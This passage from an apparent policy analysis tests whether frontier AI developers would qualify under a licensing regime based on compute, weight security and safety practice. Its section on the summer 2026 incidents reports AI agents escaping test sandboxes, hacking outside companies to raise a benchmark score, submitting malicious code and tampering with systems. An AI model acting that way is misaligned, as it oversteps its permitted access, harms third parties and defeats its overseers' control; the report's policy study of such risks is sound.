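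A rule about training chips would still not cover some copies of the models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on hardware over which OpenAI has no operational control. That hardware may amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also serve Claude to their customers. The security of the weights therefore depends partly on companies other than the license applicant.

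### Model weights

Anthropic has published the most detailed list of controls. On a page about the history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the measures it was planning in October 2024, many of which it said were already in place. Anyone who needed the weights would get only temporary access, and would have to use a hardware key, give a reason and get a colleague's approval. Fake weight files on the network would reveal intruders who touched them. The list resembles RAND's description of SL3, but Anthropic called the list non-binding.

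Anthropic's name for its current protections, ASL-3, resembles RAND's SL3, but the two standards treat insiders differently. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop them. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its own standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, as well as employees working under pressure from a state. Until then it had excluded only highly sophisticated, state-compromised insiders. According to the changelog in Anthropic's current policy, the danger at that level was that many people would get an unguarded model that could help with biological weapons, and Anthropic thought they were more likely to get it by tricking the model past its safeguards than by stealing the weights.

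That may be a fair judgment about biological weapons, but it is less reassuring to a licensing body, which would worry about a foreign state getting the weights regardless of how that state meant to use them.

Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for more dangerous models, including those that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons or could automate AI research. But it presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following such recommendations unilaterally. It does promise to pursue ambitious research projects on security, which it has begun.

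The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires security controls for models that reach its "High" level of dangerous capability. The 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework recommends protections on RAND's security scale, rising to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. All three companies have published security commitments, so they all pass the lenient setting.

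All three companies fail the strict setting because no auditor or government agency has publicly confirmed that any of them has reached SL3. Anthropic comes closest to having a process that could produce such evidence. About once a year it commissions an outside review of its compliance with the policy, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed procedure, not whether a thief could steal the weights. All three do well on the other half of the strict setting because they keep the weights of their strongest models private, though OpenAI and Google have published those of some smaller models.

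The best-known thefts and leaks involve know-how and code. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about its technology, The New York Times reported a year later. US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Ding had legitimate access to Google's systems, and SL3 adds insiders like him to the threats covered by SL2. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code.

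Outsiders or employees could steal a model's weights, and now the model itself could leak them too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by its own models. That summer's incidents made the precaution look sensible.

### Frameworks and outside testing

All three companies publish a safety framework, which is enough for the lenient setting. Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses internally and hasn't released. The August report disclosed two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, the stronger of which Anthropic's staff already used heavily. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company also raised its risk rating from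 "very low" to "low" for its models tampering with an organization's systems or decisions.

Reports like this would be useful to a licensing body, since a regulator that examined only released models would be looking at the older ones. Anthropic writes the reports itself, though. Its policy requires an outside reviewer only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and when the published version leaves out important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review.

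Some of Anthropic's claims of success are also self-reported. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reports that in October it met a goal it had set itself, to find weaknesses in its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounties combined. It compared the results of an automated system it had built to attack the safeguards with those of bounties it ran between April and September.

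The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it runs a broader set of tests and works with a variety of outside testers. But OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and the index's reviewers wanted the company to assess the risks of using a model internally before most staff have access to it, not afterwards. Google DeepMind had added manipulation, misalignment and internal use to its framework, but the reviewers couldn't tell which body inside Google could stop a release that executives wanted.

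That last complaint also applies to Anthropic. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must approve it only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are just as risky.

The strict setting requires outside testing before release, and each company has some on record. The British and American government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said it had given the UK AI Security Institute early access. Anthropic has gone further by placing evaluators inside the company. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that METR and SecureBio, two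 nonprofits that study dangerous AI capabilities, and the consulting firm Accenture have "employee-like access" to its models. Amodei writes that the White House has since advocated similar steps for the whole industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence.

Anthropic got a C+ in the index, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. All three pass the strict setting, which requires at least a C, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no margin.

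### The pledges to pause

In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic made a promise that a licensing body would have welcomed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The promise remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025), which described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

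In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to pause development. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's current policy argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the strongest models.

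Anthropic's remaining commitments depend on its competitors. If Anthropic is clearly the only company about to have a model that can automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor at that level can make such a case, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could easily copy, it will make a serious effort to copy it but won't necessarily wait. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether any of these situations applies.

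The index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges, some of them citing competitors, and said that this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates of stronger action against catastrophic risk. But anyone can confirm Anthropic's retreat, at least, by comparing the old and new versions of its policy.

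The weakened pledges don't change the results, since neither setting of the safety test requires a promise to pause. They would matter to a real regime, which could make the old promise a condition of the license. Anthropic dropped it mainly because its competitors had no such obligation, and a license would bind the competitors that joined. If strong developers stayed outside, most likely in China, the companies could make the same argument again with some justification.

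### The incidents of summer 2026

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two companies. These were Hugging Face, where developers share models, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training its models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

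Nine days later, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for testing, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. In a separate test in July, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorized actions, including submitting malicious code to a real software project.

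Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic knew about both faults when it ran the tests, because it had described them in earlier reports on its models. In October it reported more unintended actions by Claude, this time on real websites.

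Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also suspended the riskier kinds of training on unreleased models for several weeks, as well as outside cybersecurity tests of those models. Suspending the tests is awkward for a licensing body because the strict setting requires outside testing before release, yet for a while Anthropic's safest option was to pause some of it. A regime would need standards for the testers' own systems as well as the developers'.

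Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (September 2, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal such a pause. OpenAI had thus already paused once by then, and the September pause that Constantin reports appears to be another.

CyberScoop lists Google and Meta among the companies whose models escaped from test environments that summer, but gives no details of what Google's models did. Detailed accounts of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents exist largely because those companies disclosed what had happened, so the lack of detail about Google doesn't show that it is the safest of the three. Outside testers have also found gaps in how developers monitor the AI agents they use internally.

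At the end of November, Anthropic announced a further delay of about six weeks. The Associated Press's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a delay in training, while CyberScoop describes a delay in releasing a model and letting employees use it. Both may be right, since Amodei mentions paused releases and restricted internal use, and Anthropic has also put off its next training run. The releases had to wait because the filters that catch misuse weren't yet good enough for the stronger models. Amodei said he might extend the delay if progress by January was disappointing.

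Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped work at their own expense, though no pledge required it, and an inspector should count that in their favor. But the summer's pauses came after their models had broken into other people's systems, which a license is supposed to prevent. Anthropic's delay in November is the better example because the company acted before release.

### Results

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
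| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute, lenient | Passes outright | Passes outright | Passes outright |
| Compute, strict | Passes on outside estimates | Passes on outside estimates | Passes on outside estimates |
| Model weights, lenient | Passes on its own word | Passes on its own word | Passes on its own word |
| Model weights, strict | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Safety practice, lenient | Passes outright | Passes outright | Passes outright |
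| Safety practice, strict | Passes (C+) | Passes, at the pass mark (C) | Passes, at the pass mark (C) |

The passes in the last row are the least certain, because the index predates the summer's incidents. If those incidents lowered OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's score by a third of a grade in the next edition, that company would fail. Anthropic would still pass after the same drop.

The failures on model weights would be the easiest to reverse if the companies' security is already good enough. An auditor or a government agency would have to examine each company and confirm publicly that it meets SL3, without revealing how. Companies that fall short would need more time. Those that pass would still be one level below SL4, which Anthropic recommends for the most dangerous models.

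## Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the newer American companies

A licensing regime based on compute alone would admit Meta and xAI alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but neither Meta nor xAI scores close to a C in the safety index. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia own or make the chips that others train on but have trained few large models. Several well-funded startups have ordered chips but have no large model. All of these companies are American, so the home-state test doesn't distinguish between them.

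### Meta

Meta held about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI counts 2.3 million H100-equivalents and thinks about 1.7 million of them were running. Roughly half of those served the systems that pick posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram feeds, which are large AI models too. Epoch AI therefore estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds Meta's frontier models, had 996,000 H100-equivalents, including some rented ones, with a 90% range of 606,000 to 1.64 million. Across that range, a 90-day run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would use between 7% and 18% of the division's chips.

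The estimated split of Meta's chips between feeds and frontier models rests partly on analysts' offhand remarks on a podcast. The split matters less for a license than it would at Google. Meta is the only one of the five American hyperscalers that is not a major cloud company, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). It therefore has few outside customers entitled to use its chips, and could move the chips from advertising to training whenever it liked.

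Meta's past models meet the lenient compute setting. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, on 16,000 H100s with roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice as much as GPT-4. Its largest disclosed run of 2025, Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s. By the earlier calculation, those chips would perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, just short of the strict threshold.

Meta probably passes the strict setting, based on the same kind of outside estimate as the first three developers. The evidence for a run above 10^26 FLOP comes from its newest models. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced two models trained at Prometheus, a "gigawatt-scale" data center, starting from larger base models than before. At the 900 H100-equivalents per megawatt that Epoch AI found for OpenAI's fleet, a gigawatt would power about 900,000 H100-equivalents. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 4% of them.

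Whether Meta publishes its weights depends on the model:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Glimmer, a family of small models for laptops | August | Published |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September | Meta would not say whether it would publish them |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, its strongest models | October 12 | Not published |
| Muse Spark Open | October 15 | Published |

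Meta released Muse Glimmer with a 6,500-word essay by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and a promise to open Muse Spark 1.2 as well (Fortune, 2026). In the essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg calls balance of power "the foundation of safety" and objects to any plan that would restrict superintelligence to a few institutions. The September entry is from Constantin (2026), *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

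Meta meets one of the two requirements of the strict weights setting because, despite its reputation for open weights, it keeps its strongest weights private. It fails the other because no outsider has publicly confirmed that it meets SL3. It passes the lenient setting based on its own statements. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta commits to including an overview of its weight security in the safety report for each frontier model.

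The strict setting looks weak when applied to Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Apple desktop computers. Three months earlier, Meta (2026) had found that a previous version, Muse Spark 1.1, reached the company's "high risk" threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta released that version after adding several layers of protection, which it judged had reduced the risk to moderate or lower. It gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and says the model met the company's thresholds for release, but anyone who downloads the model can remove those safeguards.

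A rule that protects only a developer's strongest weights lets it publish its second-strongest, however dangerous they are. As the frontier advances, the models it may publish get stronger too. It would be better for a real regime to forbid publication above a fixed level of dangerous capability. Meta partly recognizes the problem in its framework, where it says it would update its safety report if it moved a model from closed to open release. But when Meta published Muse Spark Open's weights, it said that the full evaluation report would be "available soon." If a late evaluation finds a problem, a developer can still restrict or withdraw a hosted model, but it can't recall published weights.

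The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Meta a D+, and it rose from sixth place to fourth. They credited Meta for a framework with more detail on how it identifies risks and for rewarding outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risks. The framework got a C-, the best grade in that area outside the top three companies, but Meta got an F for existential safety. The reviewers wanted measurable thresholds and some way to audit the framework. They also thought Meta had undermined a reasonable whistleblowing policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

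Even a better grade might not have been enough, because Meta's framework brings in outside experts only "where appropriate". The Chief AI Officer both oversees the risk assessments and approves the release. So Meta passes the lenient safety setting and fails the strict one. Meta's managers could remove the main obstacles by changing their own rules, which would not be true of a chip shortage.

### xAI

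SpaceX bought xAI, the maker of the Grok models, and Epoch AI now calls the laboratory SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates that it had between 600,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with figures of 615,000 in its September announcement and 635,000 in its documentation. The range is much narrower than Meta's because nearly all the chips were in two data centers near Memphis, and SpaceX has to inform its shareholders about them. Colossus 1 held about 276,000 H100-equivalents and Colossus 2 about 278,000. Rented chips and smaller sites made up the rest.

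By mid-2026 the two sites had grown to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. SpaceX has leased some of that to Anthropic, leaving about 1.1 million for its own laboratory. It was due to rent Google 110,000 Nvidia chips, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents, from October. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.8 million by early 2027, and in November its *AI data centers* listed Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data center. Even after all the leases, the laboratory should have several times the 110,000 H100-equivalents that a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP requires.

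xAI's training record is also probably sufficient. The first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1, which began operating in September 2024, could perform 2.7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. xAI passes both compute settings, though its pass on the strict one relies on outside estimates.

xAI got an F in the index and fell from fourth place to seventh. A year earlier, it had got a D with a slightly higher score than Meta's. The reviewers listed no progress and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team or of any continuing work on existential safety. Their most damaging criticism was that the company's tests for dangerous capabilities had "gaping holes", including no data on whether its models could automate AI research. They also found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

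Unlike the if-then rules described earlier, xAI's framework sets thresholds without committing the company to any action when a model crosses one. xAI could find that a model had crossed its threshold for helping to make a biological weapon and release it anyway without breaking its own rules. It would still pass the lenient setting, level with Anthropic, because it has published a framework. This is a serious fault in the lenient setting, and a licensing body could fix it by reading the framework and rejecting any threshold with no consequence attached.

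In its August 2025 framework, xAI promised to secure its model weights well enough to stop a motivated thief who did not work for a state. That is a published commitment, so xAI passes the lenient setting. Like everyone else, it fails the strict setting because it lacks outside confirmation.

A regime that required only a compute test and two published documents would license xAI, which the reviewers thought had no meaningful safety team. Licensing xAI would give the regime some power over the company, which the regime would lose by refusing. A refusal would stop xAI's training runs if its home state had joined the regime. Otherwise xAI would continue outside the regime, with one of the largest stocks of chips in the world.

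### Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia

Microsoft rents chips to OpenAI, and Amazon rents them to Anthropic, but both companies also build their own models. In May 2026, an Epoch AI analyst wrote that he did not know much about either company's internal frontier efforts, but that they might have a lot of compute given the companies' size.

In August 2025, Microsoft introduced a text model called MAI-1-preview and said it had used about 15,000 H100s to train it. At the efficiency assumed earlier, those chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 22 days, so Microsoft probably passes the lenient compute setting. There is no comparable evidence of a run above 10^26. If Microsoft has not attempted one, the reason may be that its agreement with OpenAI restricted it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own until October 2025. Its short training record is therefore weak evidence of what it could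 do now.

Amazon makes the Nova models. It fails even the lenient setting because there is no figure for their training compute. It could probably reverse that result quickly by showing an inspector its training records.

Nvidia, by contrast, passes the lenient setting on a model it released in 2024. It trained Nemotron-4 340B, which has 340 billion parameters, on about 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token:

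- 6 × 340 billion × 9 trillion = about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, so it fails the strict weights setting. All three companies published safety frameworks in early 2025 and pass the lenient safety setting. They fail the strict safety setting because the index does not grade them.

If these companies stopped training models and only supplied compute, their need for a license would depend on what they hold and what they can control.

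A chipmaker loses physical control of a chip once it sells it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025. Regulators would want to know who bought them, which would require sales records and export controls. They would gain nothing by testing Nvidia's own models before letting it sell chips.

A cloud company that rents out chips still controls the building, so it can cut off a training run or fail to keep thieves out. A data center license of the kind Smith proposed would cover this by requiring physical security, access for inspectors and reports of very large computing jobs. The company's own safety framework for models would be irrelevant to this license.

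Microsoft and Amazon also hold copies of other developers' weights to serve those models to their customers. A company with a copy should meet the same weights test as the developer, even if it has never trained a model. Only a company that trains frontier models would need the full license.

Under this division, the same company could need two or three permissions, but Anthropic could keep using Colossus 1 even if regulators refused xAI a license to develop models.

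### Companies with chips but no record

Three newer companies have raised billions of dollars without showing that they have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP.

**Safe Superintelligence.** Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the company in 2024. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion. It says it will build one product, a safe superintelligence, so it may have no earlier model for outsiders to test. In July 2026 it agreed to partner with Nvidia to deploy Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

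**Thinking Machines.** Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started the company, which raised about $2 billion in July 2025. Its first product was a service for adapting other developers' open models. FutureSearch links it to a one-gigawatt commitment from Nvidia. Even at the computing power per gigawatt of OpenAI's older chips, that would be about 900,000 H100-equivalents, eight times the minimum under the strict setting.

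Two former DeepMind researchers founded **Reflection AI** in 2024. It raised $2 billion in October 2025 and plans to publish the weights of its frontier models. It rents chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month.

Google's deal with SpaceX costs $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100-equivalents, or about $3,300 each. At that price, Reflection's rent would get it roughly 46,000. If it ran all of them without a break, it could pass 10^26 FLOP in under 11 weeks and 3 × 10^26 in about seven months. At a lower price, it would have more chips and both runs would be shorter. The rent comes to $1.8 billion a year, nearly all of the money Reflection raised in 2025, so keeping the chips depends on its next round of funding.

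A test based on past training runs would exclude all three, because each would need a license to train the model that would qualify it for one. Regulators could avoid this by allowing every newcomer one unlicensed run above the threshold, but that would let the developers they know least about do what the license is meant to control.

Past compute also measures a developer's spending better than its achievements. In April, Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that Muse Spark could match Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with "over an order of magnitude less compute". A newcomer using methods as efficient as Meta's could match an older 10^25 FLOP model with less than 10^24 and still fail the lenient setting. Meta could count Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released because the model was too disappointing or too expensive to run. Training records also never expire, so Nvidia would keep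 its pass from 2024 even if it never trained another large model.

xAI's early history shows how quickly a newcomer can overtake such a test. It was founded in 2023 and trained Grok 2 the next year on 20,000 rented H100s, which could not reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. By September 2024 it had 100,000 chips of its own and could. A strict test of past training in mid-2024 would have excluded it only months before it had the means to pass, and if the regime had also banned unlicensed runs, that exclusion would have been permanent.

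Under a test based on secured chips, a company could qualify before its first large training run by showing contracts for the chips, delivery dates and the money to pay for them. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines might then pass if Nvidia delivered. Reflection would be a close case, depending on how long a training run the regime would accept.

The test has two drawbacks. First, chips on order are easy to announce and hard to verify, so a company could qualify on a partnership that later shrank. Second, the test would give the companies that allocate chips a say in who gets a license. Nvidia decides whom to supply first and has invested in some of its customers. The company that Reflection leases from also owns xAI, a competitor, and could end Reflection's eligibility by ending the lease.

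A provisional license could deal with the first problem. It might cover a single training run, on named chips, up to a stated number of operations. Inspectors would check the applicant's security before the run began, and outsiders would test the model before anyone used it widely. If the chips never arrived, the license would lapse. The second problem is harder because a regime could hardly order Nvidia to sell chips to every startup that applied, though the lease conditions suggested for Anthropic and OpenAI would help protect a run already under way.

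Chips alone would not get these three through the other tests. None has a known frontier safety framework or a detailed public commitment on weight security. They could write both in a few weeks, long before they could build a training record. But a new company's documents would be untested promises, which is a good reason for the regime to rely on inspections during its first run. Reflection would also have to abandon its plan to publish its strongest weights to pass the strict setting.

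### Results

"Unproven" counts as a failure.

| Applicant | Compute, lenient | Compute, strict | Model weights, lenient | Model weights, strict | Safety practice, lenient | Safety practice, strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Passes | Passes on estimates | Passes on its own word | Fails | Passes | Fails (D+) |
| xAI | Passes | Passes on estimates | Passes on its own word | Fails | Passes | Fails (F) |
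| Microsoft | Passes on estimates | Unproven | Passes on its own word | Fails | Passes | Fails (no grade) |
| Amazon | Unproven | Unproven | Passes on its own word | Fails | Passes | Fails (no grade) |
| Nvidia | Passes | Unproven | Unproven | Fails | Passes | Fails (no grade) |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven | Fails | Unproven | Fails (no grade) |
| Thinking Machines | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven | Fails | Unproven | Fails (no grade) |
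| Reflection AI | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven | Fails | Unproven | Fails (no grade) |

The results for Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are the most likely to change after an inspection, because they depend mostly on figures and grades that aren't public. After a week at Amazon, an inspector could well find that the company passes all three tests at their lenient settings. An inspection of the same length would be unlikely to improve xAI's result, because the reviewers complained that the rules themselves were missing.

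## Chinese developers

Chinese companies publish more of their strongest models than American companies do, but they disclose much less about how they train and protect them. This puts them at a disadvantage in a licensing regime where applicants have to prove their case. Six Chinese developers are close enough to the frontier to apply. DeepSeek is a Hangzhou laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models, and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, makes Hunyuan. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes Doubao. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which makes GLM, are younger companies based in Beijing.

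None of the six Chinese developers passes all three tests at the lenient setting, mostly because of missing documents. At the strict setting, chips are also an obstacle.

### How much compute China has

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned a little over 5% of the world's AI computing power, and their share was falling, according to Epoch AI. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were about a quarter of the total, so China's share was a little over 1 million. Anthropic was using roughly that much, and Chinese companies also need those chips to run chatbots, shopping searches and video feeds.

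A 10^25 FLOP run would use 3,700 H100s, less than half a percent of this stock, for three months. The strict setting requires enough chips for 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about a tenth of the stock. A startup is unlikely to get that many, and the large internet companies would have to divert chips from their products.

The consultancy Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024. The main Nvidia chip on sale in China that year was the H20, which was weakened to comply with US export limits and has about 15% of an H100's rated speed. If every chip was an H20, each order was equivalent to about 34,000 H100s, slightly fewer than required for a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP. Both companies have also bought chips in other years, so they could probably complete such a run, but with little computing capacity to spare.

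Epoch AI's 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024, and the trade continued in 2025. Each year of smuggling on that scale could raise the national total by up to a tenth. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips China would need to catch up with the American cloud companies.

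Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Its best chip that year, the Ascend 910C, was rated at about 80% of an H100, so that output would equal at most about 160,000 H100s. The usable computing power is probably lower because most Chinese developers write their software for Nvidia chips, and about a dozen domestic chipmakers sell alternatives that don't work with one another.

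As a chip supplier, Huawei would be in the same position as Nvidia, but it also limits what the regime could enforce. Several of the proposals described earlier would punish outsiders by denying them chips, and that threat weakens as Huawei makes more chips.

The US has loosened its policy on direct chip sales to China. BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, moved exports of Nvidia's H200 to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same rated speed, so a developer that got 110,000 of them would meet the strict chip requirement.

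### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Since November 2023, the United States has required a license to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary abroad, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Chinese companies could still rent chips from foreign owners, but a BIS (2026) rule that took effect on November 19 closed much of that gap.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how it works. A seller needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with:

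- one H100: 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 units
- 12 million ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

At the efficiency assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take about 15 months to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run and about 12 years to complete a 10^26 FLOP run. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. A Chinese developer could keep each of several unconnected sites below the threshold, which would help it serve users but not train one large model.

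Data centers that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a license, until February 17, 2027. The rule also adds license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies.

Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

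*US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Moonshot has also dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Renting a B300, one of the Blackwell chips, cost $7.19 an hour in late November, so $150 million would buy about 21 million hours. If a B300 does the work of 2.5 H100s, that is enough for about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well past the lenient threshold and two-thirds of the way to the strict one.

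Moonshot's leases now depend on licenses from the US Commerce Department, so the department could decide whether a Chinese applicant passes the compute test. A lease can also involve several countries. The New York Times reported, according to The Business Times, that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Malaysian data center.

An applicant proves its compute to inspectors by showing its chips, but some Chinese developers may have chips they can't safely show. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's banned GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Moonshot's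 disclosures pointed to export-grade Nvidia chips and an unnamed second supplier (James, *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena*, 2026).

TechCentral.ie's *US v China* reports that BIS is formally investigating Moonshot and other Chinese companies. A complete chip inventory could therefore become evidence against a license applicant. If the United States belonged to the licensing regime, Chinese developers would want a guarantee that inspectors wouldn't share their records with American investigators. Without one, they would have reason to undercount their chips.

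### The largest known training runs

The best-documented Chinese training run is DeepSeek-V3's, from late 2024. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee recounts that DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, at $2 per chip-hour. That makes about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections to other chips. At 35% of peak speed, the run comes to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the lenient threshold. Allen stresses that the cost covered only the final pretraining run, not the hundreds of earlier experiments.

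For other models, the developers' own papers and model pages give enough information to estimate training compute, at six operations per parameter for each token. Most of these models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of their parameters for each token, so the estimate counts only that part.

| Model | Developer | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
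| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunyuan-Large (2024) | Tencent | 52 billion | 7 trillion | 2 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Moonshot | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | DeepSeek | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 (2026) | Z.ai | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 7 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | Alibaba | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 8 × 10^24 |
| Pangu Ultra (2025) | Huawei | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 |

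The two methods give nearly the same result for DeepSeek-V3, so the rule seems good enough here. The only run above 10^25 FLOP is Pangu Ultra, which the chip supplier Huawei trained on 8,192 of its own chips. This shows that a Chinese developer can reach the lenient threshold without Nvidia chips.

Newer models have probably passed 10^25 FLOP too. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, against 1 trillion for K2. If K3 uses the same share of its parameters per token as K2, it would have reached 10^25 FLOP after training on about 19 trillion tokens, slightly more than K2 was trained on. It would have needed about 190 trillion to reach 10^26.

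Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from 2025, has more than 1 trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Alibaba hasn't said how many of those parameters the model uses for each token. If the share is the same as in the largest open Qwen3 model, training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. With K2's much smaller share, the estimate drops to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the licensing threshold.

These estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, so they can't show that a developer qualifies. ByteDance publishes no comparable figures for its flagship Doubao models. Public evidence therefore doesn't show that any of the six developers qualifies at the lenient setting, though an inspector with access to the training records would probably confirm within a day that most of them do. There is no public evidence of a Chinese training run above 10^26 FLOP.

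### How far behind the models are

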